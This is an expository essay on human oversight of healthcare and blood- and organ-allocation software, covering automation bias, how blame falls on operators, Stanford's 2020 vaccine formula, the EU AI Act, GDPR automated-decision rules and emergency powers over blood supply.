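In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82 and 46 per cent.

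A radiologist can catch the error by looking at the image again, but a laboratory scientist who receives a recommended order for 11 units may have nothing comparable to check it against, so automation bias could be harder to resist. But a fixed rule is easier to understand than a model trained on thousands of images, and staff who know how the order was calculated can often see what the calculation left out.

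*Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) describes the legal concerns of ten physicians. All ten worried that colleagues would rely on AI without thinking critically, which could itself be negligent. But the mock-juror experiments suggest that a doctor who rejects correct advice may be judged more harshly than one who accepts wrong advice, so fear of liability may reinforce automation bias.

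### Blame without control

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argues that when a partly automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little real control. She calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) apply a similar argument to healthcare in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, warning that clinicians could unfairly absorb the legal liability for errors over which they have limited control.

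In a hypothetical case, software at a blood service proposes sending the last four O D negative units to hospital A, and dispatches them after 10 seconds unless a coordinator objects. The screen shows only the hospital and the quantity. The coordinator would need to spend 3 minutes on calls to find out whether another hospital needs the units more. The coordinator does nothing, and a patient at hospital B dies. The log lists the dispatch as approved by the coordinator.

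The coordinator had the authority to stop the dispatch, but the 10-second limit left no time to find out whether to stop it. Objecting to every proposal would not have worked either, because checking 200 proposals in a shift for 3 minutes each would take 10 hours. Most of the responsibility belongs to whoever set the limit and decided what the screen would show.

Ten seconds is enough, however, if the screen warns that the units are the wrong blood group for a named patient and one key stops the dispatch. A coordinator who ignores that warning deserves some of the blame. Elish's argument therefore depends on what the person could learn and do in the time available. It would rarely excuse a British transplant team with 45 minutes to consider a liver, but it might excuse a drone operator with seconds before a package drops.

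In the experiment in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), 35 physicians and advanced practice providers watched simulated emergencies. In the version with AI recommendations, the advice appeared only after a voiceover had presented all the information. This order gives clinicians time to form their own view, but in a real emergency the patient would have to wait for the advice.

In principle, negligence law already makes allowance for the coordinator, because courts consider what a reasonable person could have done in the circumstances. But contracts can shift responsibility towards the user. In the American case *Sampson v. HeartWise*, described in HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, the court relied on a software licence that left the clinic with final responsibility for interpreting scans. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives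 on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* likewise expected that a doctor who trusts a machine would still be at fault if the patient died.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) partly supports Elish's argument. The researchers asked 199 Americans to divide the fault for harm involving generative AI, in cases such as a faked kidnapping and lost business data. More than a third of those who passed the checks assigned some fault to the AI itself. The researchers then told participants that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system.

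One participant at first gave the victim 10 per cent of the blame, the company 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. If the company had absorbed the AI's share, its total would have risen to 55 per cent. Instead, the participant lowered the company's share to 30 per cent and raised the victim's to 25 and the user's to 45.

In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, at least part of its share of the blame went to the user or the victim. Some of this was arithmetic, since everyone's share rises when one party drops out. After allowing for that, Nguyen and colleagues still found a shift away from the company in 26 of 95 judgements. Blame therefore moves towards the user or the victim fairly often, though in most cases the company kept at least roughly its proportional share. None of the cases involved a clinician.

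### Stanford's vaccine formula

People in charge can also blame the software. In December 2020, Stanford Medicine in California had 5,000 doses in its first allocation of coronavirus vaccine, too few for all its staff, so it used a formula to decide who should go first. Only seven of its more than 1,300 residents and fellows (doctors in training) made the list. Many residents were treating Covid patients in person, while some senior doctors working from home received priority.

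A committee created Stanford's vaccine formula to distribute doses ethically and fairly, according to SorryWatch's *Why would we second guess the algorithm*. The formula used no machine learning. PBS's *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* explains that people wrote the rules and the software carried them out.

Stanford's medical residents were at a disadvantage in the vaccine calculation because they were young and had no fixed work location to enter, according to a chief resident's email described in *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020), a ProPublica report republished by Route Fifty. Including age was reasonable because older people face a greater risk from Covid, but a critic quoted by Government Technology pointed out that it could put a 68-year-old radiologist working from a spacious home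 ahead of a 29-year-old who worked in the emergency department every day.

Someone could have found the error by counting the people selected in each job. Only seven of 1,300 residents were selected, about half of one per cent, which should have prompted questions. In a letter quoted by Michigan Public (2020), residents wrote that they understood leaders had identified the error on 15 December and decided not to revise the plan before its release. If so, leaders had the authority and time to override the result. A day would have been enough to move some residents up the list by hand while the committee corrected the formula.

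On Friday 18 December, about 100 residents and fellows protested at an event celebrating the first vaccinations. Tim Morrison, who directed the ambulatory care team, told them, "Our algorithm…clearly didn't work," according to BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020). *It's the AI's fault, not mine* reports that leaders attributed the omission to "very complex algorithms". Karen Hao, who covered the story for MIT Technology Review, told Marketplace that the formula was not very complex.

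The formula had failed, as Morrison said, but blaming it left out the people who chose its inputs and approved its results. Hospital leaders later apologised by email. Stanford quickly revised the plan to give priority to residents and other health workers, and set up a new committee to consider everyone's interests. The speed of the revision suggests that no technical obstacle had prevented an earlier one.

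### Too few overrides and too many

Fear of blame can stop staff from overriding a recommendation they believe is wrong. Mello's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* describes a teaching case in which software alerts a nurse when a patient's predicted risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, reaches 25 per cent. If the prediction is accurate, three out of four patients just above that threshold do not have sepsis. A nurse who dismisses the alert for the fourth leaves a record of having ignored a correct warning. Acting on every alert makes blame less likely but may lead the nurse to neglect other patients.

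Clinicians interviewed for *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare* feared being sued for failing to act on a high risk score, or for acting too slowly, for example if a patient died while the clinician was off sick.

Fear of blame can also lead to more overrides, depending on which mistake others are likely to notice. A doctor who expects courts to enforce standard care may reject unusual advice that would have helped. A laboratory manager who accepts the software's order and runs out of blood may have to explain a death, but faces little consequence if ten extra units expire. Adding units to every order is therefore safer for the manager, even if it leaves other hospitals short.

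Some clinicians protect themselves by asking for another opinion. Two physicians in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* mentioned consulting other specialties before prescribing. This is sensible if the patient can wait, but in a haemorrhage it adds the same kind of delay as a required approval call.

### Protection for staff, and a fair record

One of those physicians said that following institutional guidelines "protects you from liability". A pre-authorised override can offer this protection because the clinician only has to justify judging that the patient qualified. The committee that wrote the protocol is then accountable for its terms.

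In many health systems, the employer pays the compensation when a clinician is negligent. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that this is not enough, because a lawsuit can still harm the clinician personally and professionally, and because a software developer who is never liable has no reason to improve the product.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care, which would let an injured person collect full compensation from any one defendant at fault. This rule would help patients when blame shifts from a company to a user who cannot pay. It would not necessarily protect clinicians, since a careless clinician could also be liable for the full amount.

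Removing all personal responsibility could make staff less careful. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* warns that clinicians may check AI advice less carefully when many people share responsibility. A reasonable compromise would protect staff who made an honest decision with the information and time they had, but not those who ignored a clear warning.

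To apply that distinction, a reviewer needs a record of the decision. *Augmentation or erosion?* recommends that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and that they give a reason other than that the system produced it. But one physician in the 2025 interviews worried that documenting either choice could increase liability risk. If the hospital asks for reasons only when staff override the software, overriding takes more work and carries more risk than agreeing.

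Hospitals could reduce this imbalance by also reviewing a sample of accepted recommendations. The software could record what the screen displayed, how long the person had to respond and what error rate the hospital had told staff to expect. Reviewers could then see how little the logged approval meant for the coordinator who had 10 seconds. The log should also keep the original entry when someone changes it, because rewritten answers in American organ offer records made some acceptances look like refusals.

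## What the law requires of human oversight

Negligence law judges a decision after harm has occurred, but some newer laws require organisations to put a person in control of their software beforehand. In Europe these are mainly the EU's AI Act and the data protection rules on automated decisions. A separate EU regulation on blood, tissues and cells covers who may set safety standards aside and how countries must prepare for shortages.

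The AI Act has the most detailed requirements for human override of software, but they probably do not apply to most allocation systems, because those systems run on fixed rules.

### What the developer must provide

The AI Act's main duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the software or specify them for the organisation that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the wording as amended to July 2026.

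The blood service coordinator in the previous section had 10 seconds to stop a dispatch. That case shows what each clause would mean in practice, if we assume the software is AI and counts as high-risk.

The provider must enable the coordinator to understand what the software can and cannot do, and to notice when it is behaving oddly. The coordinator would need to know, for instance, that the software has no information about an operation booked that morning. A related clause requires that the coordinator be able to interpret the output correctly, which is hardly possible when the screen shows no reason for the choice.

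The coordinator must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough to prevent it, because even a coordinator who knows about the bias cannot check a proposal in 10 seconds.

Another clause of Article 14 covers the power to disregard, override or reverse an output, or not to use the system in a particular situation. That power differs from the authority to give a scarce unit to someone else. In the UK liver scheme, for example, a surgeon can decline a liver for the named patient but cannot redirect it. An EU network with the same rule could probably still comply by letting a duty officer reverse the ranking, because Article 14 does not specify who must hold the power and its clauses apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

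Finally, the person must be able to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". A delivery drone, for example, might land by parachute. Patients still need blood after an allocation system stops, so stopping it is safe only if somebody is ready to allocate the blood by hand.

Article 14 sets no minimum time for a decision. The better reading is that the 10-second design still fails, because the article requires effective oversight and the coordinator cannot find out in that time whether to press the button. The design would comply on a narrow reading, under which a working button is enough. The article also does not require anyone to check a particular recommendation. It requires separate confirmation by two people only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, with some exceptions.

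### What the hospital or blood service must do

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*). The July 2026 amendments left this duty unchanged (Eduverse, *Obligations of providers and deployers*).

Support may be the hardest of these for a busy service to provide. The coordinator cannot spend 3 minutes on calls about each of a shift's 200 proposals. If only 10 of them involved the last few units of a blood group, the service could hold those for the coordinator to decide and let the rest proceed automatically, and the calls would take half an hour.

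The deployer must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. That is long enough to investigate a death soon after it happens, but the logs may be gone by the time a woman learns, during a pregnancy three years later, that a transfusion left her with a dangerous antibody. Deployers must also suspend a system if they have reason to think using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or rights, which is another reason to keep a manual procedure ready.

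### Whether an allocation system counts as AI

These duties apply only if the software is an AI system. The Act's definition, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 14 Human oversight*, requires that the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, exclude software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. An order-up-to level and the computer check behind electronic issue are both such rules. Machine learning that forecasts demand for blood would normally meet the definition.

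A score like the one used to allocate livers in Britain is harder to classify under the AI Act. Estimating its weights from past patients' records resembles machine learning, but the software then only does arithmetic with those weights. The Act does not apply to the British scheme, but an EU transplant network with a similar score would face this question.

### Whether it is high-risk

Under the Act, an AI system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, or because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the list with examples. None of the examples for essential services, which the Commission's *Essential Services* page sets out, involves blood or organs. The table compares allocation software with the closest examples, assuming that the software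 is AI.

| What the software does | Closest example in the draft | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts emergency calls and sends ambulances | Classifying emergency calls and routing responders | High-risk |
| Ranks patients in an emergency department | Prioritising patients there | High-risk |
| Ranks patients for a public transplant service | Sharing out limited hours of home care | Probably high-risk |
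| Chooses which hospital gets the last units of blood | Recommending where to send staff in a wildfire | Doubtful |
| Forecasts a hospital's demand for blood | Estimating healing times to manage beds | Probably not high-risk |

The case for including organ ranking rests on a category that covers public authorities' decisions on who is eligible for essential public assistance, including healthcare services. The draft largely answers an objection a transplant network could raise, that everyone on its waiting list is already eligible and the software only sets the order. The draft treats software that prioritises applications for income support as high-risk when resources are limited, because the order affects when people get help and whether they get it. This reasoning applies more strongly to ranking patients for a liver, since a patient may die before the next suitable one appears.

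The scope of the category is still somewhat uncertain. *Essential Services Spotlight*, by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, questions how the recitals' broad description of essential services relates to the provisions that make a system high-risk.

This category covers decisions about people, so stock allocation fits it badly. The draft excludes software that assesses companies' claims for reimbursement, and a hospital's order for 30 units also concerns an organisation. A patient may die if the order goes unfilled, but the software has not assessed any patient.

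The emergency dispatch category covers software that sends out emergency first response services or sets their priority, whether or not it assesses an individual. The draft leaves the definition of those services mainly to national law. If a country included urgent blood deliveries, software that decided which hospital's drone left first could be high-risk. Software that only forecast a blood service's demand for the next week would not be, because it would not dispatch anything. In the draft's wildfire examples, general forecasting is outside the category, but software that triggers a dispatch or clearly recommends where to send staff is inside it.

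Software that helps choose treatment for a particular patient may also be a medical device. If it is AI and the device rules require an independent body to assess it before sale, it is high-risk as a product. Emergency triage software can be high-risk either as a product or because of its use. Software that only forecasts stock is unlikely to be a medical device, because it has no medical purpose for any one patient.

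Developers cannot avoid the high-risk label by adding a human approval step, because, as the European Commission explains, human involvement does not change what a system is for. A listed system can be exempt if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, such as summarising medical reports for an official who then reads the relevant parts. But the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate someone's health, behaviour or other characteristics. A score that predicts how long a patient will live almost certainly counts as profiling.

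The draft is not binding, but it will influence how national authorities interpret the Act, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026). The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. An example about organs or blood would remove much of the doubt.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

The duties for systems on the Annex III list were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. According to the law firm CMS, the new date for AI in regulated products is 2 August 2028. The National Law Review includes medical devices in this group.

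The duties generally apply to systems already in use only if their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, as datalawgy explains in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. A public transplant service that introduced a high-risk ranking system in November 2027 could therefore run it unchanged for more than two and a half years before the duties applied, whereas they would apply from the first day if it introduced the same system in January 2028.

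### Decisions taken without a person

Data protection law can cover software that the AI Act does not, because it applies whether or not the software is AI. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. The rules are stricter for decisions based on health data, which require explicit consent or a substantial public interest laid down in law.

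In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign off whatever the software produces. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated a woman's credit score, and a bank that used such scores refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision, but the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it.

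The same reasoning could apply to a patient fortieth in line for a liver. Surgeons consider whether to accept the organ for the patients at the top, but nobody looks at the fortieth patient's case, so the score effectively determines that someone else comes first. The ruling concerned credit, so a court would have to accept the comparison. If it did, the transplant service would need a legal basis for automated ranking and safeguards for the patient, normally including a way to obtain human intervention and contest the result.

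In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 and permits more automated decisions than before, but keeps tight limits on those that use health data. A decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and organisations must consider how far it depends on profiling. A person subject to a significant decision that is solely automated must be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. UK courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but do not have to follow it.

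It would be hard to show that the British liver scheme meets the test of meaningful involvement, because committees chose the formula and surgeons respond to each offer, but neither decides where a particular patient should rank. If a court found this involvement insufficient, young patients with low scores would have a legal basis for challenging their priority that the present appeals panel does not offer. Such a challenge would not help during a 45-minute offer, because organisations generally have a month to respond to a request under data protection law.

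These rights give almost no protection when the decision concerns a hospital's stock, because they cover only decisions about the individual who holds them. An order for 11 units is a decision about stock, even if the software used patients' blood counts to calculate it, as Nova Scotia's does. A patient who later goes without blood has suffered a serious effect, but there was no decision about them to contest. There would be one if software refused a unit that a hospital had requested for a named patient.

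### Emergency powers over blood

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1938* (2024) sets standards for "substances of human origin", which include blood, tissues and cells but not whole organs. It mostly applies from 7 August 2027, when it replaces the existing EU directives on blood and on tissues and cells. Its provisions on release and supply do not depend on what software a service uses, and they name the people and bodies who may make exceptions:

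| Power | Who holds it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Set a blood establishment's criteria for allocation | A physician whom the establishment appoints | At least two years' relevant experience |
| Release a unit that falls short of the standards | The same physician, who authorises a releasing officer | Benefit outweighs risk, no alternative, documented request from the treating doctor, patient's consent |
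| Permit a product without the usual authorisation in a health emergency | The national regulator | Treatment cannot wait, the patients' lives are in danger and they have no alternative |
| Relax other standards in a disaster or war | The member state | No other measure would reduce the risk to life |

Exceptional release might be too slow for a patient who is bleeding heavily, because the treating doctor must confirm in a documented request that they know of and agree to the departure from the rules, and the physician must record an assessment of the benefits and risks. American rules let a doctor sign for emergency blood afterwards.

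However, these conditions probably do not apply when staff take uncrossmatched group O cells from a hospital refrigerator. The regulation treats blood in a hospital's local stock as already released, and its recitals leave clinical decisions about transfusion to national law. The conditions matter more when a blood establishment wants to send out platelets before it has finished testing them for infection. The physician may delegate certain listed tasks to trained staff, but exceptional release is not expressly among them. An establishment should therefore decide in advance who can authorise exceptional release at night.

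Every member state must have an emergency plan for shortages and review it at least every four years. The plan must define the regulators' powers and include a way to prioritise critical substances according to specific medical needs. A substance is critical if a shortage of it would seriously endanger patients. Organisations that supply critical substances must have their own emergency plans and monitor their stocks continuously. They must also alert the regulator without undue delay if a shortage that seriously threatens health has caused, or will probably cause, treatment to be cancelled or postponed.

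Regulators must be able to obtain an overview of the stock available in their territory. England, where the regulation does not apply, lacked such an overview of hospital stock during its amber alert. The regulation leaves each country to decide who chooses when two hospitals need the same blood, and it sets no deadline for the choice. A national plan could therefore formally meet the requirement even if the choice fell to a committee that takes a day to convene.

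The regulation also directs organisations to use technology that reduces human error wherever possible. This favours safeguards such as barcode checks and usefully balances the AI Act's emphasis on people catching the software's mistakes.

### Whether people can do what these laws ask

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the technology policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies from several countries. Some restricted fully automated decisions, others required that officials keep discretion over the software's advice, and others required human involvement to be meaningful. Green argued that all of them rely on abilities that people mostly lack. In the studies he reviewed, people often accepted wrong recommendations, and when they overrode the software, they often made the decision worse.

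He also objects that oversight rules can do harm even when nobody overrides a decision. An agency can adopt a poor algorithm, point to the official who approves each result, and blame that official when the algorithm fails. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economic institute ZEW, similarly says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see oversight as a cure-all.

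Green wants to move the burden from the individual to the institution, without removing people from decisions. Under his proposal, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works, before adopting it. The public could then review and approve the plan. The American requirement to publish fast routes for placing organs before use is a step in this direction.

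The evidence on overrides is arguably more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. In the studies of stock orders, people's overrides tended to help when they had specific information the software lacked, as a laboratory manager often does. Green's argument is more persuasive when the person sees the same data as the software and has less time to consider it.

Another reply is that good design can make oversight effective. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) argues that an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, adequate information, enough self-control to act on it, and intentions that suit the role. The coordinator with 10 seconds has the power but lacks the information. A surgeon asked whether a liver should go to their own patient or a stranger is well informed but has conflicting loyalties, which is why the English guidance on rationing blood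 recommends decision-makers who are not treating the patients.

Article 14 addresses the first two conditions fairly directly, and Article 26 adds training and support. Neither requires proof that the person will catch errors, which is the evidence Green wants. A blood service could collect some of that evidence in a rehearsal by mixing 50 deliberately wrong proposals with ordinary ones, at a normal workload. If coordinators caught 45 of them with three minutes per decision but only 5 with ten seconds, the service would know that it needed either a longer time limit or a different safeguard.
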